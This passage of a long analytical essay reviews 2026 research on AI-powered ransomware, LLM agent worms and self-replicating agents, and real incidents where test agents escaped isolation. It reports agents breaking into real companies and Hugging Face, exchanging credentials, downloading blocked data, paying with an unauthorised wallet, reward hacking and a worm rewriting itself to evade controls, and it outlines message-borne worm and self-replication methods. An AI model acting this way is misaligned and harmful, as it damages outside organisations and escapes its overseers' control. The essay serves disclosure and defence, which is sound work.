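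The team's ethics statement says that all experiments took place in a controlled, isolated environment and that "no usable ransomware samples were released". The upload to VirusTotal seems inconsistent with this, since an unconnected company obtained the program there. The team may be relying on the word "usable", because the program does not work outside the laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*. That limits the harm a copy could do by itself, but a skilled attacker could still learn from it. Raz told CyberScoop that the team had withheld many scripts and records for fear of helping attackers, so its members had thought about release and apparently did not count the upload as one.

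### How far the correction travelled

ESET learned that the ransomware was NYU's work two days after announcing it, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The correction on ESET's report is dated 3 September. In it, ESET (2025) wrote that the study's researchers had contacted the company and that their prototype closely resembled the samples, but maintained that the samples were "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware".

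That claim is defensible only if a file that has harmed no one counts as a "case". Raz and colleagues cite earlier academic work that used language models to produce working ransomware, and they claim only to be the first, to their knowledge, to have a model run the whole attack. Slashdot's *AI Agent Executes 'First' End-To-End Ransomware Attack* reported that in July 2026 the security company Sysdig described what it considered the first real ransomware attack carried out from start to finish by an AI agent.

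ESET had been fairly careful about the threat itself, reporting no actual attacks and judging PromptLock to be a proof of concept or unfinished work. The Hacker News (2025) likewise said nobody knew who had made it. But the next day Witts (2025), in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, described it as "in the wild", and Tom's Hardware, in the subtitle of *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered*, credited hackers with finding a practical use for local AI models. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, also carried the first version in *PromptLock* but kept ESET's view that it was a proof of concept.

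Tom's Hardware later reported that the ransomware was a university project, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. CyberScoop named the NYU team on 5 September, and SC Media's *Novel PromptLock ransomware developed by NYU researchers* relayed its report.

Some of the corrected articles contained new mistakes. CyberScoop wrote that ESET had claimed to find the ransomware in the wild, and iTnews wrote that ESET had attributed it to malicious actors. ESET's report contains neither claim. iTnews also wrote that the models had identified 63 to 96 percent of sensitive files. On average, the smaller model identified 63 percent and the larger model identified 69 percent. The 96 percent figure is the larger model's average for attacking the files it had selected.

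Splunk's *Analytics Story*, an entry in the security company's catalogue of detection rules, also gets PromptLock partly wrong. It correctly calls PromptLock a proof of concept but describes it as the first known malware to use generative AI in an attack. ESET's claim covered only ransomware, and Raz and colleagues cite an earlier prototype that used a language model to write keylogging code.

The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classified the event as a hazard because it had harmed nobody. But the OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* labels two articles listed under the event as incidents, which means harm had occurred. One of them, from 6 September, still announced the discovery of the first AI-powered ransomware. The monitor's explanation is that the program directly causes harm by encrypting users' data, but there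 were no victims. A count of incidents based on these labels would include an attack that never happened.

### What a label would have prevented

A note beside the upload giving the university's name and an e-mail address would probably have prevented the confusion over who made PromptLock. Cherepanov could have written to the team before ESET announced anything. Some reporters might still have exaggerated the danger, but they would have had no reason to speculate about hackers.

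Criminals could write the same note, so an analyst needs a way to check it. The NYU team could have published its files' fingerprints, short codes that each identify one exact file, on a university web page. ESET published fingerprints for seven PromptLock samples so that other defenders could recognise them, and the team could have sent the same list to anti-virus companies before uploading anything. Fingerprints don't reveal how a program works, and they change if anyone alters the file, so a criminal's modified version would not match.

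Putting the label inside the program is less reliable, because a scanner might react to the label instead of the dangerous code and spoil the test. The EICAR test file avoids this because anti-virus companies have agreed to recognise it. A new prototype has no such agreement, so its developers need to tell the companies about it themselves.

Labelling the upload would not have made it private. If the team wanted to know only whether scanners would detect the program, it could have run several scanners on its own isolated machines. That would have taken more work and covered fewer products, but nobody outside the team would have received a copy.

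Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because the mistaken reports brought wide coverage and got people talking about defences. He was probably right about the publicity, but the reports also left readers believing that criminals were already using such a program, when the evidence showed only that someone could build one. There was much better evidence that criminals were using AI for extortion that summer. CyberScoop pointed to a report from Anthropic about someone who had used its model, Claude, against at least 17 organisations.

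ESET had correctly judged that the program was probably a proof of concept, but didn't know who had written it. Raz was therefore wrong to tell iTnews that the confusion showed such systems were "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts".

### Two worms among LLM agents

In 2026, two academic teams built worms that spread between LLM agents by sending them messages. Both teams told the affected developers before publishing, but they made different decisions about whether to name the products.

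*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, a free program with more than 40,000 active installations that lets users run an agent on their own computers and talk to it through ordinary messaging services. Zhang and colleagues criticised Morris II for relying on simplified assistants in "toy sandboxes", and used an unmodified copy of OpenClaw instead. One message could make an agent change its permanent instructions, so that it carried out the attacker's orders after each restart and sent the worm to other agents.

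In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) attacked three agent programs, which they called Frameworks A, B and C, and showed a worm passing from one to another.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Zha and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Where the worm ran | Isolated private network | Test systems with the authors' own accounts and agents |
| Whom they told first | OpenClaw's developers | Maintainers of all three programs |
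| What they withheld | Key parts of the payload | Product names, versions, payloads, scripts and the location of the weaknesses |
| Main result | 63% of attacks succeeded in 2,250 trials | The worm reached three agents in a row in every program |
| Plan for further release | Agree the scope with OpenClaw after repairs | Wait for fixes or an agreed date |

Zhang and colleagues found that an existing OpenClaw setting that confines the agent's tools to a sandbox stopped the worm completely. Written warnings in the agent's instructions were much less effective, and even the strictest reduced the worm's success rate only from 65% to 37%. Because OpenClaw was named, its users can turn on the sandbox today, whereas users of Framework B do not know that the findings apply to them.

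Leaving the three programs unnamed gives maintainers time, but probably less than it seems to. All three are open source, and Zha and Wang describe the features the programs share. They also mention OpenClaw as an example of the general design, without saying whether they tested it. A skilled attacker could list the likely candidates and examine their code. Withholding the payloads and exact weak points is more useful, especially against less skilled attackers.

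Some of the secrecy had no obvious security benefit. Zha and Wang report that agents followed malicious text more often through one channel than through another, but give the rates only as "High" and "Lower". They also report 100% success with two models without giving the number of trials. Knowing the number of trials would barely help an attacker, and other researchers need it to judge the result. Zhang and colleagues withheld parts of their payload but published detailed success rates.

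Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that they have made a minimal implementation public, but in their ethics section they write that they will settle what to release with OpenClaw's developers after the repairs. Unless the public version was harmless or the developers had already agreed to it, the release came before the agreement that was supposed to govern it. They also adapted the worm to a second product, Hermes Agent, and got past its security scanner. They name Hermes and outline how they did it, but in their disclosure statement they mention a report only to OpenClaw.

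### What a maintainer can do

Coordinated disclosure can help OpenClaw's users because its developers, like Microsoft in 2001, can change the product for everyone. They could ship OpenClaw with its sandbox switched on, which would protect new users who had never heard of AgentWorm.

Wider use of OpenClaw's sandbox would probably help a lot of people. Zhang and colleagues searched public OpenClaw configuration files and found the sandbox enabled in none of 36 backups and none of 14 active deployments. They concluded that no operator uses it, but the sample is too small to show that. The method they used for the backups, applied to the 14 active deployments, allows a true rate of up to about 23%, and people who post their settings online may not be typical. Still, enabling the sandbox is clearly not standard practice.

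A safer default also has to be tolerable for users. One operator complained that approving the agent's commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and went back to an older version. Developers who hear about a worm privately have time to fix problems like this before they impose a restriction on everyone.

Maintainers can also add defences that users cannot, because they control the program's design. Zha and Wang designed one that tracks text from outsiders, even after an agent has saved it, and stops that text from leading to risky actions. They proved that it blocks the kind of worm they studied, provided the program checks every relevant file read and every risky action. It worked in their tests, but they tested it on only one of the three programs.

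Many agents share the design that causes the weakness, so private reports will reach only some of the people who need them. Publishing a general description after the first repairs can warn the rest. Zha and Wang did roughly this, but published while repairs were still under way.

The earlier prototypes had no maintainer of this kind. Morris II ran on an assistant built for the experiment, so model makers could improve their models, but there was no product to repair. PromptLock exploited no product flaw and ran on an open-weight model that OpenAI could not recall. The NYU team could still have warned anti-virus companies, which could have added detection before anyone raised an alarm. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that runs on its own local model and works out a new attack for each machine. Private warnings can do even less about such a worm, because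 no single vendor's patch would stop it.

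## Two self-replicating agents of 2026: code released and code withheld

A team led from the University of Toronto built that worm and published its study on 2 June 2026, but withheld the code, the model's name and much of the design. On 7 May, the American group Palisade Research had published a study of self-copying agents and put its code online. In both studies a language model broke into one computer after another and set up working copies there.

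### Palisade's tests

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told agents to break into a server and install a working language model on it. The researchers built the target, a web application with one easy flaw and login details that gave control of the whole machine. The agents knew the target's address but not the flaw. A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests while running on the new machine.

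Open-weight versions of Alibaba's Qwen model copied themselves. Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because their makers keep the parameters private, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Min (2026) explained this difference clearly in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, although the article opened by describing chatbots "copying themselves".

| Model tested | What it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
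|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Palisade's headline rates leave out refusals. This makes sense for measuring capability, since people can remove an open-weight model's safety training, but it means the rates don't show that GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

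The Claude and GPT models rarely failed to break in, whereas the two Qwen models in the table failed to gain full control in about four in ten of the runs they did not refuse. Opus 4 gained full control in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies, and GPT-5 gained control in 45 of 47 runs and produced none. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reported that Palisade linked the rise in success rate from 6% to 81% to better hacking and coding. Better hacking explains very little of the rise in these tests, because even the older Claude models always got in. The newer ones were better at transferring and starting a large model, which engineers do every day for legitimate reasons.

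The equal rates for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B are also weaker evidence than they look. With so few runs, GPT-5.4's true rate could be from about 20% to 50%. The tasks differed too, since GPT-5.4 had to move a model of about 119 gigabytes in one long session, while Qwen3.6-27B moved its own smaller files and handed that job to a second agent.

Palisade also ran a chain across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one instruction at the start, and each copy then attacked the next machine through a different flaw. They stopped the chain after three hops, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes. One completed chain shows that such replication is possible, but Air and colleagues don't say how many attempts it took. In related tests where the agents had to launch the next attack themselves, only three of 48 runs produced a working copy.

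Containment was fairly loose. Most tests ran on a closed network inside one server, but some agents downloaded Qwen from a public website unprompted, so they evidently had Internet access. The four rented machines communicated through public Internet addresses. The main restraint the paper describes is that the instructions named the target.

### The Toronto team's tests

The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single graphics processor (GPU). The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual computers, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. None ran security software, and each had at least one weakness, such as a publicly known flaw or a bad setting, that the worm had to find for itself.

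The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time. On average, the worm:

- identified the weakness on 31.3 computers;
- gained administrator's rights on 23.1;
- installed a running copy of itself on 20.4;
- reached about five generations of copies, with a maximum of seven.

The worm exploited 23.1 of the network's 33 computers, or 70%. The paper says that it exploited 73.8% of the network, which is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of computers whose weakness the worm had identified. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, also told Fortune's readers that it had broken into nearly three-quarters of the machines.

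Only 44% of individual attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded, but the worm made up for this because new copies kept retrying machines that earlier ones had failed to enter. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model, whereas Slammer had infected most of its victims around the world in ten minutes.

In the main runs, the copies shared the laboratory's GPUs instead of running their own models. This let the team simulate several networks at once. The claim that the worm can run on stolen computing power therefore rests on a smaller test, in which it set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

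Three extra computers had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. The test network had no direct Internet connection, and the worm retrieved information about the flaws from a store that the researchers had supplied, although Goldman wrote that it could read new advisories online. Given only one document with public exploit instructions, the worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on two of the flaws. This changes the old dispute over publishing exploits, because the worm could use published instructions without a human reading them, while Slammer's author needed some skill to turn Litchfield's code into a worm.

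The Toronto team took containment much more seriously than Palisade did. A few times, the worm rewrote its own code to get past security controls on a machine. The researchers had placed the barriers that blocked outgoing traffic outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change them. A separate check prevented anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the laboratory, much like the safety mechanism that Calgary's students had to build into their viruses. Because a worm that edits its own code might also falsify its records, the team inspected the infected machines directly.

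### Two cases for publishing

| | Palisade Research | Toronto-led team |
|---|---|---|
| What they built | Instructions for agents, most of them running on existing programs, and four vulnerable web applications | A purpose-built worm with no means of hiding |
| Where it ran | A closed network on one server, then four rented machines on the Internet | An isolated virtual network |
| Whom they told first | Nobody, as far as the paper says | University offices and Canadian government bodies |
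| What they released | Paper, instructions, set-up scripts, the targets' source code, records of runs and a simulator | Paper, results and signs for detection, with vetted access and an open test network to follow |
| What they claimed | Self-replication is "no longer hypothetical" | Self-sustaining AI-driven threats are "no longer theoretical" |

Air and colleagues give no reasons for releasing their code, and their paper has no ethics section, but the study's design suggests a reasonable case for release. They invented the targets, so they exposed no flaw in anyone's product. The agent programs that ran the open-weight models were already public, and the team had not tuned them for the task, so an experienced attacker would gain little from the code. Other researchers can repeat the test on newer models, which is useful when results go out of date within months.

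The release could help beginners more, because it saves them the work of assembling the parts. The most sensitive part is probably the instructions that make each copy start the next attack. But readers also need those instructions to judge how much an agent did for itself. Palisade could have published the records and the targets, and supplied the instructions for the chain on request. The paper doesn't say whether anyone considered this.

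The Toronto team gave its reasons for doing the research and disclosing the findings before the introduction of *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, and again in a set of questions and answers about the paper. Public debate had focused on the largest models, and small, free ones were assumed to be too weak to be dangerous. The researchers wanted to test that assumption. They also thought criminals and governments were probably doing similar work, so "not disclosing these findings would be unethical".

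This is a version of the argument that somebody else will publish anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should not rely on. The argument is stronger here because the team used it to justify a warning. If attackers are already building such worms, defenders need to know that the worms work. Not all defenders need the code, and the team didn't release it. The team also decided against improvements the experiment didn't need that would have made the worm harder to notice.

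### The critics and the replies

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed out that Palisade's agents had not decided on their own to reproduce. The researchers had told them to, given them tools and aimed them at weak machines. Air and colleagues agree that they measured capability, not propensity. They cite the UK AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, although its measure of self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

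The objection is strong against reading the study as evidence that AI systems want to escape, but it doesn't apply to the study's other threat model, in which a criminal orders an agent to replicate itself.

In August 2026, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* described a later test in which agents had an ordinary programming job, converting the same system into different languages. None of them knew about the others. When they noticed conflicting changes, they wrote self-replicating malware against one another within four hours. Nobody had asked them to do that, but the researchers had created the conflict. Researchers would need to repeat the test, with and without a rival, to show how often agents do this and why.

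Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a Swiss business school, told Live Science that Palisade's agent was "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling". Palisade had claimed nothing about consciousness, but the rest of his description is accurate. The planner is important because administrators could not stop such a worm the way they did in 1988, by closing a few fixed routes. Casanova-Mazet did think the speed of improvement was new.

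The weak targets are a more serious limitation. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called the Toronto worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment" in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*. He thought even basic monitoring could have flagged its scanning and repeated attacks. The Toronto team accepts most of this. It wanted to test how the worm reasoned about realistic weaknesses, and did not test whether the worm could find rare targets or survive active defenders. The network was also flat, meaning every computer could reach every other, and the team says even basic divisions within it would have greatly limited the spread.

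The team goes too far, though, in saying that these limitations do not constrain the wider threat. A worm keeps spreading only if each copy starts more than one further copy, on average, before someone removes it. That condition is easy to meet on a network where every machine is vulnerable and nobody removes the copies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* illustrates with invented numbers how much defences can matter. In its example, infections among two kinds of agent grow by a factor of 1.09 per generation. Isolating the agents and clearing out what the infection leaves behind cuts the factor to 0.38, so the outbreak dies out. Nobody has measured this factor for an AI worm on a defended network.

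Critics also expected network traffic to reveal such a worm. Jamieson O'Reilly, who runs a company that tests clients' defences, told Goldman that a worm with its own model has to move large files, which security teams could notice, though he expected this advantage to shrink as models get smaller. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, and that copying took only 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically needed ten days to detect an intruder. Their reply is weak for an ordinary office network, where a 119-gigabyte transfer to an unfamiliar machine would look odd. It is stronger for companies that run AI models, which also own many of the GPUs that a worm would need.

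Palisade's simulator deserves more scepticism than its experiment. According to The Decoder, it showed Opus producing 13,000 copies in 12 hours, given an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the test. Palisade called this an upper limit. The arithmetic is easy to approximate. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.81 in each round, and after 16 rounds there are

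1.81^16 ≈ 13,000

But Opus cannot copy itself. In the experiment it installed Qwen, so the copies' attacks would succeed at Qwen's rate. With Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, the same calculation gives about 100 copies.

Press coverage was better than it had been for Michelangelo or ChaosGPT. Min, Goldman, The Decoder and Live Science all told readers that the targets were deliberately vulnerable. The mistakes were mostly about background. Goldman listed Heartbleed, a software flaw, among famous worms. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* said in its headline that the worm "learns as it spreads". The worm's copies shared what they found, but the model never changed.

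### Checking a worm that nobody else can run

Palisade's release makes its results easy to check. Readers can use its run counts to calculate the success rates with refusals included, and other researchers can repeat the tests with a different model. The GPU for the smallest successful set-up rents for one or two dollars an hour, so both checking and misuse are cheap.

Readers can check some of the Toronto results from the paper alone, including the figure of 73.8%, but they cannot repeat the experiment. This matters most for one of its main conclusions. The team argues that the software around a model now limits what it can do more than the model's own ability does, and that earlier tests therefore underestimated small models. To test this, another group would have to change either the model or the software while keeping the other the same, but the team has withheld both the software and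 the model's name.

There is a good case for withholding the software, but withholding the model's name is harder to justify. Publishing the name would save attackers some trial and error, but a limited number of capable open-weight models fit on one GPU, and a determined attacker could try them. Publishing it would also tell safety testers which model to examine.

The team has promised an open test network, where anyone could measure other agents or try out detection software under the same conditions. It has also promised vetted access to the worm, so that a few outsiders could reproduce the result. In June the university was still working out how to vet applicants. The Hamburg virus laboratory's old criteria of expertise, need and trustworthiness would be a sensible start, provided that sceptics can qualify. Scientific American's main outside expert, David Lie, called the work a "wake-up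 call", but he is also at the University of Toronto and gave feedback on the manuscript.

### How long the secret can last

In 1988 programmers had copies of the Internet worm on their own machines, and the number of reconstructed versions that Spafford knew of rose from five to at least eleven in as many days. The Toronto team says its worm has never run outside the laboratory, so others would have to write their own from an incomplete description. Unless someone steals the code, the details of this worm should stay secret longer than those of the 1988 worm did.

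Withholding the code will still become less useful as models improve, because an attacker with a better model needs less help from the software around it. The Toronto team wrote special tools because its 2025 model often made mistakes when installing software. Palisade used general-purpose agent programs, and Qwen3.6-27B still succeeded in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse, though against easier targets. Another Qwen model gained control of the target in 36% of such runs, and its successor of the same size did so in 81%. Withholding the code therefore probably delays attackers by months rather than years, although neither study measured this.

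By December 2026 there appeared to be no public report of criminals using Palisade's code, or of an independent team reproducing either study. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the release did no harm. Investigators linked Slammer to Litchfield and Mebroot to BootRoot by comparing code, but an agent writes much of its attack anew each time, which leaves less code to compare. In Palisade's chain, however, each machine also received the original instructions, so an investigator could recognise the published text if a criminal reused it unchanged.

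The closest follow-up came from Anthropic in October. According to *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026), its researchers described a program that split itself among 15 Android TV boxes and used a little computing power from each. Although this was a different experiment, it weakens the reassuring argument that an AI worm needs powerful servers. Mousicos reported Anthropic's view that AI worms were "months away". He also wrote that Anthropic's report was the first to identify the threat, although it came four months after the Toronto study and more than two years after Morris II.

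### Whom to warn when nobody can issue a patch

Coordinated disclosure relies on somebody being able to fix the problem before publication. The Toronto team had nobody like that to notify. Its worm used flaws that were already public and mistakes that network owners had made, so the team had nothing new to tell software vendors. The maker of the open-weight model could not recall it or cut off the worm's access to it.

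The team went to the Canadian government instead, and invited other governments to get in touch. Officials advised the team on how to publish without helping attackers, and the discussions influenced its containment and its plans for access. The team does not report that anyone used the time before publication to protect networks. Telling a government first may well have made the paper safer, but it did not replace the work a vendor does to fix a flaw after receiving a report.

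Makers of detection software could have done something closer to that. The Toronto paper lists signs that its worm left behind, such as connections on unusual ports, automatically created login keys, and the same passwords used on many machines. Air and colleagues mention large file transfers, unusual GPU activity and new model servers. A team could send such a list privately to security companies and cloud companies that rent out GPUs, then publish a few weeks later, once those companies had written and tested detection rules. The Toronto team warns that a criminal could design a worm to avoid leaving these signs, so the rules would need regular updates.

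Model developers are another possible audience. Air and colleagues point out that autonomous replication no longer triggers stronger safeguards under Anthropic's safety policy, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that cannot delay a release. The two studies give both companies a reason to reconsider, though stricter rules at these companies would not change open-weight models.

Most of the remaining work falls to network owners. The Toronto worm used no flaws unknown to the public, so an owner who installs fixes and corrects bad settings removes the weaknesses it relies on. Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, said "you can't patch your way out of it", which Live Science used in its headline, and he was right that no single patch would stop the worm. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, recommended prompt patching, strong passwords and a second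 login step, the same measures people already use against ordinary attacks.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, suggested that people may have to release defensive agents onto the Internet to act as "white blood cells". Walker's colleagues had proposed a similar defence against ANIMAL in 1975. A defensive agent that enters other people's computers without permission could damage them by mistake, as the Xerox PARC and Morris worms did. The Toronto team makes a safer proposal, to adapt its worm so that organisations can find and repair weaknesses in their own networks. Those organisations would need either the code the team is withholding or a similar tool from someone else, so defenders as well as scientists have an interest in whom the university trusts with it.

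## Agents in real systems in 2026, compared with the demonstrations

Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm attacked computers because researchers told them to. That same year, agents that AI companies were testing broke into real systems that nobody had told them to attack. These cases, and attacks in which criminals deliberately used agents, let us check whether the earlier demonstrations had warned of the right dangers.

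### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic disclosed four cases in which a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which means breaking into a machine on a made-up network to find hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions described a simulation without Internet access and set no limits on where to search. But the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises.

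In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a fictional company and attacked a real one whose website had the same name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programmers install software. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added the fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

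In its technical report on its best-known case, OpenAI wrote that it was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. The agents used a previously unknown flaw in an internal service to break out of their isolated test environment and reach the Internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, might hold solutions to the exercises, and broke into it. They also left one another notes containing credentials and commands.

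Anthropic and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full capabilities. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases across the four companies, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

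Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 Internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to publish reports on agents that had misbehaved. It released the first six under its new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) and had released 19 by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent with a research task downloaded hospital data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, an agent paid for something it needed with a cryptocurrency wallet whose details it had found online. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose a further case, in which its agents took over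 a German-language wiki and used it to share tips for cheating on tests (Fortune, 2026).

| Agent and task | What failed | Harm | Happened | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, security exercise | Test machines were online, and the fictional target shared a real company's name | Credentials and several hundred rows of data taken, records deleted | April 2026 or later | 30 July |
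| Claude Mythos 5, security exercise | Test machines were online | Malicious package ran on 15 systems, one firm's database entered | April or later | 30 July |
| Anthropic research model, security exercise | Test machines were online | One company's application broken into | April or later | 30 July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, security exercise | Test machines were online | Outside systems broken into | January | September |
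| OpenAI models, ExploitGym | Agents broke out of isolation | Code run on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, four private code repositories copied | 11–13 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI model, research task | Agent got past a website's access controls | 24 years of hospital bed data downloaded | June | October |
| OpenAI model, test task | Agent used a wallet that testers had not given it | Unauthorised payment | 26 June | October |
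| OpenAI agents, tests | Agents could edit an outside wiki | More than 15,000 edits | From mid-May | September, by outsiders |

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. The company had already reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, and it announced this the next day.

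OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. On 26 May one of its teams saw agents exchanging notes and getting online against the rules. On 27 June an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that someone had taken over the internal service, and they shut it down. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were back on the Internet. The agents ran on OpenAI's own machines, so the company could halt them much as the stop packet had halted the PARC worm, but first somebody had to understand what was happening. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

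Anthropic found its cases by searching old records after it read about OpenAI's. It went through 141,006 test runs, identified three incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing. The first search missed the Opus 4.6 case. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

The wiki case became public because outside researchers documented the edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", and that the industry needed standards for reporting such events. One example may be enough to describe a type of misbehaviour, but measuring how often it happens, or checking whether a fix has worked, requires reports of repeat cases too.

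### Attacks that people ordered

None of these cases shows what criminals do with agents. The best evidence on that comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and it changed during the autumn. In late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, and experts had still not seen one in early November (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks.

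The statements are compatible. Attackers can give an agent work they would otherwise do themselves, so the number of AI-assisted attacks can grow faster than the total number of attacks. Victims' reports also take time to reach an agency.

The attackers used frameworks that let a language model operate hacking tools, which developers had originally built for testing defences. They combined these with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools offered nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. The agents also generated a lot of conspicuous network activity, which makes them easy to detect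 for now. The NCSC thought that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

This finding is strong evidence that people are using agents in real attacks. It is weaker evidence about how much damage those agents do, because the agency reports "a marked rise" without giving a figure and relies partly on what victims report. The frameworks also revive the argument over SATAN, since both were tools for defenders that anyone could use against someone else's network. Palisade's code was not among the six frameworks the NCSC named.

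### What the test incidents show about propensity

Models in a capture-the-flag exercise are told to attack something, so the useful evidence about what they tend to do on their own is what each model did when signs appeared that its target was outside the exercise.

In July Anthropic wrote that the models had believed the real systems were part of the simulation, and it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it withdrew that reading, and said it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" from Claude's own statements. By then it had run experiments. Researchers restarted each model from points in the original record, changed the evidence in front of it, and watched whether it still attacked:

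- Mythos 5 mostly carried on when they made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this.
- The research model, which had stopped of its own accord in July's account, continued the attack in most of the reruns.

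The third result overturns Anthropic's suggestion in July that more advanced models might behave better. Anthropic based this on the fact that only its newest model stopped when it recognised a real target, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. The reruns showed that the model's good behaviour was probably luck.

Anthropic also built a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack. A model could complete the task only by cheating, and could find notes from other agents on how to break in. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked in any run. A version of Opus 4.8 trained to be more willing to "reward hack", or exploit faults in the scoring instead of doing the task, attacked in 38% of runs. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who explains that when a scoring program fails to notice cheating, it rewards it, and the model becomes more likely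 to cheat again. Anthropic's comparison has a proper control and supports this explanation.

Finding no attacks in the other models is only weak evidence that they never attack. The error range around the 38% is consistent with 19 attacks in 50 runs. If the other models also had 50 runs each, a true rate of up to about 7% would be compatible with seeing no attacks. The real incidents were much rarer. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, though most of those runs probably never gave the model the same opportunity to do harm. A test with a few dozen runs would usually miss behaviour that rare, but a company that runs millions of tests will still encounter it.

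Another weakness of simulations is that a model may correctly conclude that nothing in them is real. In a simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to real systems.

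A caption in its account also wrongly names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave a restricted environment in tests. The chart shows a rate of 59% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The difference may be due to chance, but it is evidence against treating Mythos 5 as an isolated bad case.

### The critique in *Lessons from a Chimp*

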